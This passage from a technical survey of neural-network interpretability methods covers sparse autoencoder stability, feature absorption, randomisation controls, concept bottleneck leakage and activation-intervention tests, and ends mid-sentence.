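In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues introduce the constraint they also used for the 32,000-concept DINOv2 dictionary: each direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors. This keeps the direction inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region containing every activation vector. Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors would take too much computation, so they first summarise the data with 32,000 K-means centres. A relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance away from its average.

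Across four training runs on DINOv2 activations, the directions learned by an ordinary TopK autoencoder had a similarity score of 0.54 after being paired between runs. The relaxed archetypal version scored 0.93 and explained almost the same share of variance (89.3%, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary one). In one pair of ordinary runs, the closest match for the second most important "rabbit" concept had a similarity of only 0.58.

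Nelson and colleagues got a stability score of 0.84 for the same kind of autoencoder on the same model, but they initialised the encoder to roughly invert the decoder, normalised the inputs and used a different number of active concepts. Stability therefore depends heavily on the training procedure, and a score applies to a particular setup rather than to sparse autoencoders in general.

Part of the archetypal gain may also come from crowding, because directions that have a large component in common look similar across runs even when they stand for different things. The stable rank, which measures how many dimensions a dictionary mainly occupies, fell from 142 to 6. But the effective rank, another measure of dimension, fell only from 372 to 310, so crowding is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

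Fel and colleagues found some evidence that the stable directions are also closer to ones the network uses. For each class in ResNet50, they compared the head's weights with the most similar direction in the dictionary. With 32,000 concepts, the average similarity was 0.31 for TopK and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal version. However, training tends to turn the weights for a class towards the average activation of its images, and archetypal directions are built from averages. The constraint may therefore recover class averages but not the parts, such as ears or fur, that the network combined to produce them.

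Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, change how the coefficients are computed. They suspect that training goes wrong because an autoencoder's simple encoder computes poor coefficients, which then distort the directions. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. It solves for the best sparse coefficients for each input, recalculates their sizes without the sparsity penalty so that they are not too small, updates the directions, and repeats. NMF solvers alternate between U and W in a similar way.

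Across four vision and language models, ConSDL's directions had an average similarity of 0.84 between runs, and its coefficients had an average correlation of 0.78. These scores are 18% and 36% above the average of six kinds of autoencoder, but only 2% and 13% above the best of the six on each measure. All four models are small, and the method takes more computation than an ordinary autoencoder.

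A dictionary can score high on stability even when many of its directions are near-copies of others. ConSDL also includes a penalty on similar directions that are active together, and one check left it out. Without the penalty, the stability score on CLIP was 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 directions were near-copies. With it, the score was 0.78 and only one duplicate remained, so the less stable dictionary was clearly more useful.

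### Larger dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that a larger dictionary adds some concepts missing from a smaller one but also repeats information the smaller one already contains. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 concepts, and added directions from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A direction contributed something new if adding it lowered the reconstruction error. The error rose when the smaller dictionary already contained much the same information, because the combined dictionary then counted it twice.

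The smaller dictionary was incomplete, because adding concepts that had no close match in it usually lowered the error. Of the 1,536 concepts in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3.

Other concepts in the larger dictionaries refined existing ones. In feature splitting, one broad concept becomes several narrow ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B that had one concept for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. This does little harm, since both concepts are easy to recognise and a user can combine them.

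But some directions in the larger dictionaries each resembled several directions in a smaller one, as if those had been merged. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, six concepts are enough to describe every combination, but each coloured shape needs two active concepts, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine concepts can give "blue square" its own direction, so only one concept needs to be active. The sparsity penalty favours this even if the network handles colour and shape separately. It would favour the scenes dictionary over the parts dictionary for the same reason.

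To test whether real concepts are combinations of this kind, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It described 49,152 directions with 2,304 more basic ones, using about four for each. The direction for "Einstein" split into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given such a list, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching concept from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

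The basic directions explained only 55% of the variance of the original ones, so the parts do not fully account for "Einstein". A sensible decomposition also doesn't prove that GPT-2 builds the concept from those parts. But the result undermines the assumption that having one direction and a clear name makes a concept in a large dictionary a basic unit.

ConSDL gave the most consistent results across seeds, but in one example it was less consistent across dictionary sizes than ReLU and TopK autoencoders. It had one concept for golden retrievers in a small dictionary and six related ones, for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies, in a dictionary four times as large. The autoencoders kept almost exactly the same retriever direction at both sizes.

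### When a concept has holes

Feature absorption is more harmful than splitting because a concept stops responding to some inputs that its name covers. Chanin and colleagues found a concept in Gemma 2 2B that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", which activated a separate concept for that word instead.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" contains one unit of each. Describing the word with both concepts gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The autoencoder can instead point the "short" direction halfway between the two and leave "starts with S" inactive. The word then needs only one coefficient, √2 ≈ 1.41, so the penalty is lower and the reconstruction is just as good. The merged direction is never wrong, because the word "short" always starts with S.

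Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another. In an artificial example with four features, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one could occur only alongside another, absorption appeared as predicted, and the concept for the more general feature did not activate when the more specific feature was present.

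In Gemma, the "short" direction contained a small component of "starts with S", and the high coefficient on "short" made up for the component's small size. Removing the "short" concept greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" component out of the direction, removing what was left had no significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not eliminate it. They point out that absorption is a particular problem when a concept is meant to detect every case of a behaviour such as deception.

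### One dictionary for several models

Finding the same concepts in several independently trained networks would suggest that the concepts are more than by-products of one extraction run. But each network has its own activation space, so researchers first need a way to compare these spaces. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) reports that earlier methods such as USAE and SPARC give each concept the same number in every model but keep a separate set of directions for each model.

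Zhu and Luo's method, GB-SAE, learns one set of directions for all the models. A fixed random projection first maps each model's activations to vectors of the same length, and one encoder then computes coefficients for every model. Each concept has a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1, that sets how much of its coefficient goes to the shared dictionary and how much to the model's private one. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises differences between the models' shared coefficients for the same image.

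For the vision models ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, GB-SAE's shared dictionary explained on average 54% of the variance, and its shared and private dictionaries together explained 60%. A standard autoencoder trained on a single model explained 71%. USAE explained 20% and SPARC 41% when rebuilding one model's activations from another's coefficients. This is a harder task than GB-SAE's, which computes the coefficients from the same model whose activations it rebuilds.

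The agreement between models is weak evidence that they learned the same concepts independently, because the training rewards agreement. A test on a model left out of the training is more informative. Zhu and Luo froze the encoder and the shared dictionary and applied them to CLIP, training only a linear adapter and a new private dictionary. The shared dictionary explained about half of the variance. The private dictionary added about 33 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the original models, so much of what the method reconstructed for CLIP was outside the shared concepts.

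Zhu and Luo also describe the concepts as faithful, but they tested this with a new linear classifier instead of the models' own heads. They trained the classifier on each model's projected and averaged activations, ran it on the rebuilt versions, and then kept or removed the most important concepts. With only the top ten shared concepts, the classifier gave the same label as with the full dictionary for 62% to 88% of images, compared with 26% to 48% when those ten were removed. This shows that a few concepts contain much of the information a classifier needs to label the image. As with probes, though, the original network may ignore information that a new classifier can use.

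### Can more than one dictionary be right?

Given this instability, Paulo and Belrose treat a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Nelson and colleagues, however, argue that if the aim is to find a network's true mechanism, two runs that produce different mechanisms cannot both be correct.

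Which view is right depends on what someone concludes from the dictionary. One unit of canvas adds 1 to the "tent" score, and so does one unit of campsite. Both statements can be true, and either dictionary could help a user find photographs of tents or predict how the score will change. But the two dictionaries differ in how many concepts they give for a decision, how they rank them and whether any of them counted against the label. Someone who reports that "the network used one concept, campsite" is therefore attributing to the network a result that depends on the choice of dictionary.

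A linear head gives no reason to prefer either description, because the contributions add up to the same score however we divide the activations. A nonlinear head can provide one. For example, if its next step set any water activation below a threshold to zero, the network would be handling water separately from canvas, and the parts dictionary would describe that step better. Finding such evidence requires studying h, but the methods compared here mostly look for stability in A.

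A dictionary can also easily be stable for reasons unrelated to what the network computes. A solver that starts from the same values every time returns the same dictionary, even if many others fit equally well. In the tent example, the archetypal constraint would always select the scenes dictionary, even if the network handled canvas and water separately, because canvas alone and water alone lie outside the convex hull of the two photographs. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, the most stable method, a version of NMF that also builds its directions from data, was the worst at recovering known objects from artificial collages.

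In tests on artificial data, Choi and colleagues found that dictionaries that agreed more across runs were usually closer to the true one (correlation 0.90). But they built those data from sparse sums of fixed directions, the structure their method assumes. They acknowledge that agreement between runs does not by itself show that a dictionary has recovered the true features.

Absorption is the clearest example of an error that repeated runs may not expose. The same sparsity penalty favors leaving "starts with S" inactive on some words in every run, so the runs could all produce a concept with the same gap. Chanin and colleagues found the gap because they had trained a separate classifier on words whose first letters they already knew.

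## Do learned concepts do better than random ones?

Repeated runs can agree on a dictionary for reasons unrelated to what the network learned, so researchers also need a control. They randomise something that should affect the result, then recalculate the score. Suppose people can name 90% of the concepts that a method extracts from a trained classifier. If they can also name 88% of the concepts it extracts from a network with random weights, the 90% is not evidence that the method found anything the trained network learned, although the method may still have done so.

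Randomising the network's weights tests whether a score depends on what the network learned. Keeping the trained network and randomising the concept directions tests whether the score depends on which directions a method finds.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this control to heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. If a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so a heatmap of the gradient must change when the weights change. But heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces a score back to the pixels, stayed the same however many layers they randomised. Such a heatmap cannot help find a fault in a network, because it would look the same without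 the fault. The heatmaps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

Adebayo and colleagues found that judging by eye can be misleading. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several layers. But the correlation between the values before and after randomising, with their signs included, fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

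Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that an explanation is good. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a heatmap of pure noise gets a nearly perfect score, because two noisy heatmaps have nothing in common. They also found that Guided Backpropagation, which fails the test, did better than several gradient methods at identifying regions whose removal lowers the network's score.

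Part of the reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues accept that a good explanation should depend on the network's weights, but they object to using this test alone to rank or reject methods.

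Most concept extraction methods do not use the head h, so randomising h alone would leave the dictionary unchanged, provided the images stayed the same. A useful control therefore has to randomise g as well.

Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50V2 with random weights and looked at the three most important concepts for "chain saw". The trained network's concepts included the engine, the saw blade and a person's head, whereas the random network's concepts mostly reflected colour. They concluded that CRAFT passes the check, but they judged only one class, by eye, and gave no measure of the difference.

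Finding colour is unsurprising, since Hermann and Lampinen's probe recovered it perfectly from an untrained network. The check rules out a method that ignores the network, but any method that works from A will return something different when A changes this much. Repeating the usual tests on the random network's concepts would be more informative. Some of those tests might give good results there too. For example, the proof that certain importance scores give the best deletion order applies to any linear head, including one with random weights.

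### Autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran such a comparison on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and several versions of each with random weights. One version was the model before training. For others, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

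They trained TopK autoencoders on all the versions and sampled 100 concepts from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each concept from texts where it was active. The language model then used the description to judge whether the concept was active on marked words in texts it was given.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but the random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one. To check that the test could detect failure, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred. The scores then fell almost to the level of guessing.

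A random network can produce such concepts because every occurrence of a word like "lawyer" starts from the same vector and passes through the same fixed weights. The resulting activations are similar, so an autoencoder can find a direction for the word. The description "the word lawyer" is then correct and its high score is justified, but the network did not have to learn anything to produce the concept.

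The same argument works for any sparse structure in the input. If an input vector is a sum of a few directions, x = zDᵀ, then multiplying it by a random matrix R gives

xR = z(DᵀR).

The directions change but the coefficients z do not. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which may add sparsity of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed structureless noise through a small random network, autoencoders could describe the output with few concepts almost as well as when the input had sparse structure.

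Concepts in the trained models did respond to a wider range of words in later layers, while those in the random models responded to only one or a few words at every depth. The usual score doesn't reflect this difference because a single word can be described as accurately as an abstract idea.

Random models do not always score so well. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores clearly separated trained single-layer models from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so sparse patterns in the input already match things people can name. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

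Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs a simple computation, which the autoencoder may describe faithfully. Their control therefore tests whether a score is evidence of learning, not whether the autoencoder is faithful to the network. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

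Artificial data lets researchers compare a learned dictionary with the directions used to generate the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations by adding up about 20 directions at a time, chosen randomly from a fixed list of 3,200. They set each autoencoder to learn 3,200 concepts, with the correct average number active at a time. They measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest match in the dictionary, using 0.8 as the threshold for a good match.

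Korznikov and colleagues tested TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a batch of inputs instead of for each input separately, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and BatchTopK found only three out of 3,200. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of coefficients for each input, which leaves less room for alternative descriptions.

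In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

These percentages count every feature equally, however rare. With this range of frequencies, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all the activity, and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%. An autoencoder that finds only the common features can therefore reconstruct much of the data. But three designs also reconstructed the data using mostly wrong directions when all features were equally common, so frequency cannot explain those failures.

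The artificial task could be harder than real ones because its data may be more crowded. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five, while the autoencoders that the same researchers mainly used on a real model had 160 active concepts in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. In other ways the task could be easier, since the artificial features were independent of one another and the autoencoders had the right dictionary size. TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features also shows that the data contained the information needed to recover them.

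Korznikov and colleagues then used SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features. The table gives the results with 20 active concepts. The match is the average similarity between each true feature and its closest concept.

| Design | Explained variance | Match with true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

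The autoencoder designs that reconstructed the data better also matched the true features better. Reconstruction can therefore help to choose between autoencoders here, even though a reconstruction score such as 0.80 makes a dictionary look much better than it is.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they randomised one part and limited or prevented its training. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 32 concepts for every dimension of the layer.

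One version of the autoencoder had fixed random directions in W, and training adjusted only the other parameters. Another let the directions change but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third fixed the weights the encoder uses to compute coefficients, and training adjusted only the directions and the thresholds for activity.

The researchers compared how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations and how well a language model could use a concept's description to predict where the concept was active. A probing test checked how accurately the most relevant concept, or the five most relevant, could identify a property such as the language of a text. An editing test measured whether swapping coefficients could change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

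In the headline results, the partly random versions nearly matched the trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These figures take the best partly random version for each test, and no single version achieved all of them. The results for BatchTopK autoencoders on one layer of Gemma show the differences:

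| | Explained variance | Probing, one concept | Probing, five concepts | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The version that matched the trained autoencoder on editing was clearly worse at probing. With five concepts, its probes were wrong 28% of the time, compared with 15% for the trained autoencoder. The version with the best probing score among the three did much worse on editing.

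Trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than partly random ones in all 30 comparisons, which covered both models, two designs and five partly random versions of each. They were also significantly better at one-concept probing in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a non-significant difference does not show that the two versions perform equally well.

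A large dictionary of random directions can reconstruct a good deal of a vector. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02. But among 73,728 random directions, the closest to any given vector has a similarity of about 0.09, which accounts for about 0.8% of the vector's squared length. A solver that repeated this step 160 times, each time fitting what was left, could rebuild more than half of a vector with no structure. CRAFT's 25 directions allow far fewer combinations, so these results do not carry over directly to its dictionaries.

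### What the partly random versions can still learn

A limit of 0.8 on cosine similarity sounds strict, but it leaves considerable room for learning. If r is the random starting direction and v is any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, then training can reach

d = 0.8r + 0.6v.

A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any feature the model might use. Training can therefore give d a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, roughly 29 times the typical similarity between random directions. If ten such concepts share the same learned part and are equally active, their random parts largely cancel when the concepts are added, and the sum has a similarity of about 0.92 with the feature.

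Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed distance of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. An individual concept is therefore extremely unlikely to match the feature at 0.8 or above, but the calculation does not rule out a useful match at 0.6.

Their own results suggest that this freedom matters. With fixed directions drawn uniformly at random, the autoencoder explained 43% of the variance and scored 0.56 on editing. When they let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.95 or higher, these figures rose to 69% and 0.68. At that limit, a unit-length direction can still have a learned component of 0.31 at right angles to its start. Letting the directions move this much closed the gap to the fully trained autoencoder by about three-fifths in explained variance and three-quarters in editing.

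The comparison shows that a dictionary can score well on editing even when none of its directions closely matches a feature of the model, so a high score does not prove that each concept is a unit of the model's computation. The comparison does not show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

Korznikov and colleagues chose this control because ordinary training seemed to behave similarly. After 5% of the training steps, most of one autoencoder's directions were still close to their random starting points, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. If directions keep part of their random start throughout training, that would also help explain why Paulo and Belrose found so many different concepts in runs with different seeds.

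The version with fixed directions has a different weakness as a control for probing, because the probes use only the coefficients, and a trained encoder still computes those. The directions also carried some information about the activations. For the main results, the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, which raised the explained variance from 43% to 57%.

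Fixing the encoder weights at random values is a better control for the meaning of individual concepts, because each coefficient then depends on a random weighted sum of the activations. This version did worse, with only about 30% of its concepts scoring above 0.7 on the description test, where guessing gives 0.5.

Even this version uses what the language model learned, because the activations come from a trained Gemma. A random direction can partly respond to a learned distinction, and the probing test chooses the most useful of 73,728 concepts for each task. Korznikov and colleagues note that some concepts in such a large dictionary will match any category by chance. A good score here has a different explanation from a good score in Heap and colleagues' control, because their control removes what the language model learned rather than part of what the autoencoder learned.

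The editing test also has a high baseline. Its score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. On one Llama layer, an autoencoder with fixed directions explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. The test barely separates a working autoencoder from a broken one on that layer, so close scores there are weak evidence about the quality of either dictionary.

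TopK's success on artificial data did not carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions were again competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP. In two of the four layers, some trained concepts looked clearer than random ones, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous. They judged the concept images by eye, as in CRAFT's check.

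They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders and do not reject autoencoders altogether. They recommend training all three partly random versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each test separately. A gap on a test that measures only the coefficients, for instance, cannot show that the directions are right.

### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

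Concept bottleneck models predict a label from a list of named concepts that their designers choose in advance, so they allow another control experiment. If the names matter, replacing them with irrelevant ones should make the predictions worse.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a bottleneck with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and used it to predict whether handwritten digits were odd or even. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer to both questions was always no. A model given only those answers could do no better than 50%, but theirs was right 69% of the time.

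The bottleneck passed on probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability than one that looks nothing like it, so the two probabilities together describe the digit's general shape. The final step of the model learned to use this information, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that concepts defined by random boundaries also leaked information, and that using more of these concepts increased the leakage. Switching to yes-or-no answers reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

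De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, tested VLG-CBM, a method that uses an object detector to label concepts automatically, on photographs of 200 bird species. When they replaced the concept names with meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza", the model was nearly as accurate as the original network, which got 76.7% right. The model needed only one or two concepts for each prediction.

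This happened because VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain species and looks for it only in photographs of those species. If the detector searches for "bird pizza" only in photographs of cardinals, every positive example shows a cardinal, so the model learns to recognise cardinals under that name. An explanation that lists this concept would be short and predict the label well, but the concept's name would be useless.

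When De Santis and colleagues searched for every concept in all the photographs, accuracy fell substantially with both real and random names. Real names did slightly better than random ones when the model could use only a few concepts.

They also tested their own method, M-CBM, which gets its concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the original network. A language model names the concepts and labels examples of them, and a new bottleneck learns from those labels. To limit leakage, they controlled the average number of concepts needed to account for 95% of the total size of the contributions to a label's score. When that average was five, M-CBM was 73.7% accurate.

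Real names gave better results than random words with three to five concepts, but the difference largely disappeared with ten or more. With enough concepts, a trained head can compensate for wrong names. De Santis and colleagues cite work in which random words matched real concepts once there were about half as many concepts as dimensions in the layer. Even with few concepts, random words gave much higher accuracy than guessing, so only the gap between real names and random words is evidence that the names matter.

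## What happens to the model's output when a concept is changed?

Scores for reconstruction, stability and naming do not show whether a network uses a concept, so researchers also change concepts in the activations and compare the outputs. The deletion test does this to rank a list of concepts. Researchers can also change a single concept to test a specific claim about it, but removing, adding and swapping the concept test different claims.

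### Removing, adding and swapping

Suppose an input has the activation vector a, and a concept has the direction w, with length 1, and the coefficient u. Removing the concept means replacing a with

a − uw.

If a network stops answering "zebra" once someone removes the "stripes" direction from its activations, it needed that direction for that answer. If the answer stays the same, the network may still have used the direction. It may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or a later component that is normally inactive may take over.

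To add a concept, the experimenter replaces the activation a with a + αw, usually for an input that lacks the concept. If the model then labels a picture of a horse "zebra", adding the direction w is enough to produce that answer in that setting. But the experimenter chooses the strength α, and a large value can push the activations far beyond anything the network normally produces.

Swapping takes the amount of the concept from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the idea with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the Colosseum sentence but replaces its activation with

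a_Colosseum + (p_Eiffel − p_Colosseum)w,

where p = a · w measures how far each activation extends along w. If the model now answers "Paris", the direction seems to carry the variable "which city". This is a more demanding test than removal, because damaging the activations could easily stop the model from saying "Rome" but would be unlikely to make it say "Paris". The amount along w also comes from a real input, although its combination with the rest of the activation may be new to the network.

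### A direction that is only half used

A direction can pass all three tests even if half of it has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a layer has two channels, one for dogs' ears and one for collars, and every dog in the data wears a collar. The two channels always have the same value, so one photograph gives (2, 2) and another gives (5, 5). The head's score for "dog" is the value of the first channel.

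An extraction method will return the direction (1, 1), because the activations vary along it. Removing it from (5, 5) leaves (0, 0), and the score falls from 5 to 0. Adding three units of it raises the score by 3. Replacing its value in the first photograph with its value from the second raises the score from 2 to 5. Changing the second channel alone has no effect on the score, so someone who named the concept "dog with a collar" and concluded that the classifier relies on collars would be wrong.

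The interventions showed that changing this direction changes the output, but not that every part of the direction contributes. Researchers can test each part's contribution by changing the parts separately or by finding inputs that contain only some of them, such as a dog without a collar.

### The interpretability illusion

Makelov and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a swap succeeds even though neither half of the direction normally carries the information to the output. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs

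0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x.

The first value is called disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is called dormant because it would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose the network runs on x = 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and we swap in the value from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the disconnected and dormant values. The first hidden value differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the swap splits this difference equally between the first two values, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x itself had been changed to 5. Swapping either the first or the second value alone would not change the output. The combined swap does because it moves part of the difference in the first value into the second, which is connected to the output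 but which the network never otherwise uses.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John visited a shop, and John handed some milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had shown that the model uses the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8, a block of neurons, contributes little to this. The team searched that MLP for a direction that would make the model answer "John" when they swapped its value between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping its value has the desired effect.

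They ran the same search on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. In the table, a 100% fall means the model no longer favors the right name on average.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
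| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP block had a large effect, but swapping the whole block, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which has no influence on the output by itself, also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed. The MLP block has 3,072 neurons but passes its result on through only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions are disconnected.

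### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a useful direction will often have a disconnected part. The dog example is a case of this, and the direction (1, 1) describes the activations correctly.

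They also argue that the proposed test would reject good directions. In the toy network, they split the third value's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part and a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would class even this obviously correct direction as an illusion.

This calculation depends on the remainder's length. The swap formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. After rescaling, the swap gives the full output of 5. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction affects the output in a network with a single linear output. The toy network therefore can't be used to tell whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that its labels are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer would make the misleading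 direction the faithful one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

Another objection, from Wu and colleagues, is that intervening on the direction in GPT-2's MLP block changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that if a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and an intervention lowers it to 50.25%, the preference has fallen by half without any real change in behaviour. That example is far from the GPT-2 case, because GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% fall in its typical preference would reduce this to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components may share a task, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own.

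Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only insert the desired answer. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting directions to many examples and testing them on different ones.

The two groups largely agree on where GPT-2 holds the information about the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, changing a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed 70% of answers, while changing one in the MLP block changed 4%. They traced most of the signal to that layer's attention heads, but no single head was enough to produce the effect, so testing heads one at a time would have missed it.

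*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) takes some precautions against this problem. Its method searches for groups of directions that share as little information as possible, rather than those whose swap has the largest effect. This criterion would exclude the misleading direction in the toy network because the remaining directions also contain x, and swapping only the misleading one would leave two contradictory values of x in the same activation. The study also intervenes in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and checks what the directions respond to.

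This danger is less direct for concept dictionaries than for DAS, because extraction methods fit the activations without searching for an effect on the output. In the toy network, every activation is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), so an extraction method would return that direction. It includes a disconnected part, like "dog with a collar", but no dormant part. The risk grows if researchers choose a concept from thousands because changing it had the desired effect, or if they add a concept at a strength that never occurs in real inputs.

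### When concepts overlap

Removing one concept also has no single meaning if its direction overlaps with another's. Suppose "wheel" is (1, 0), "tyre" is (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph contains two units of wheel and three of tyre. Its activations are

2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4).

Subtracting the two units of wheel gives (1.8, 2.4), which still extends 1.8 units in the wheel direction because of the tyre. Removing everything in the wheel direction gives (0, 2.4), but this also removes part of the tyre. If the head's score is the first channel, it falls from 3.8 to 1.8 with the first method and to 0 with the second. Both are reasonable ways to remove "wheel", so researchers have to specify which one they used.

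How often this matters depends on how the concepts occur in the data. Two directions can be similar without causing trouble if their concepts never appear together. Costa and Tolooshams measure this with effective interference, which for two concepts is

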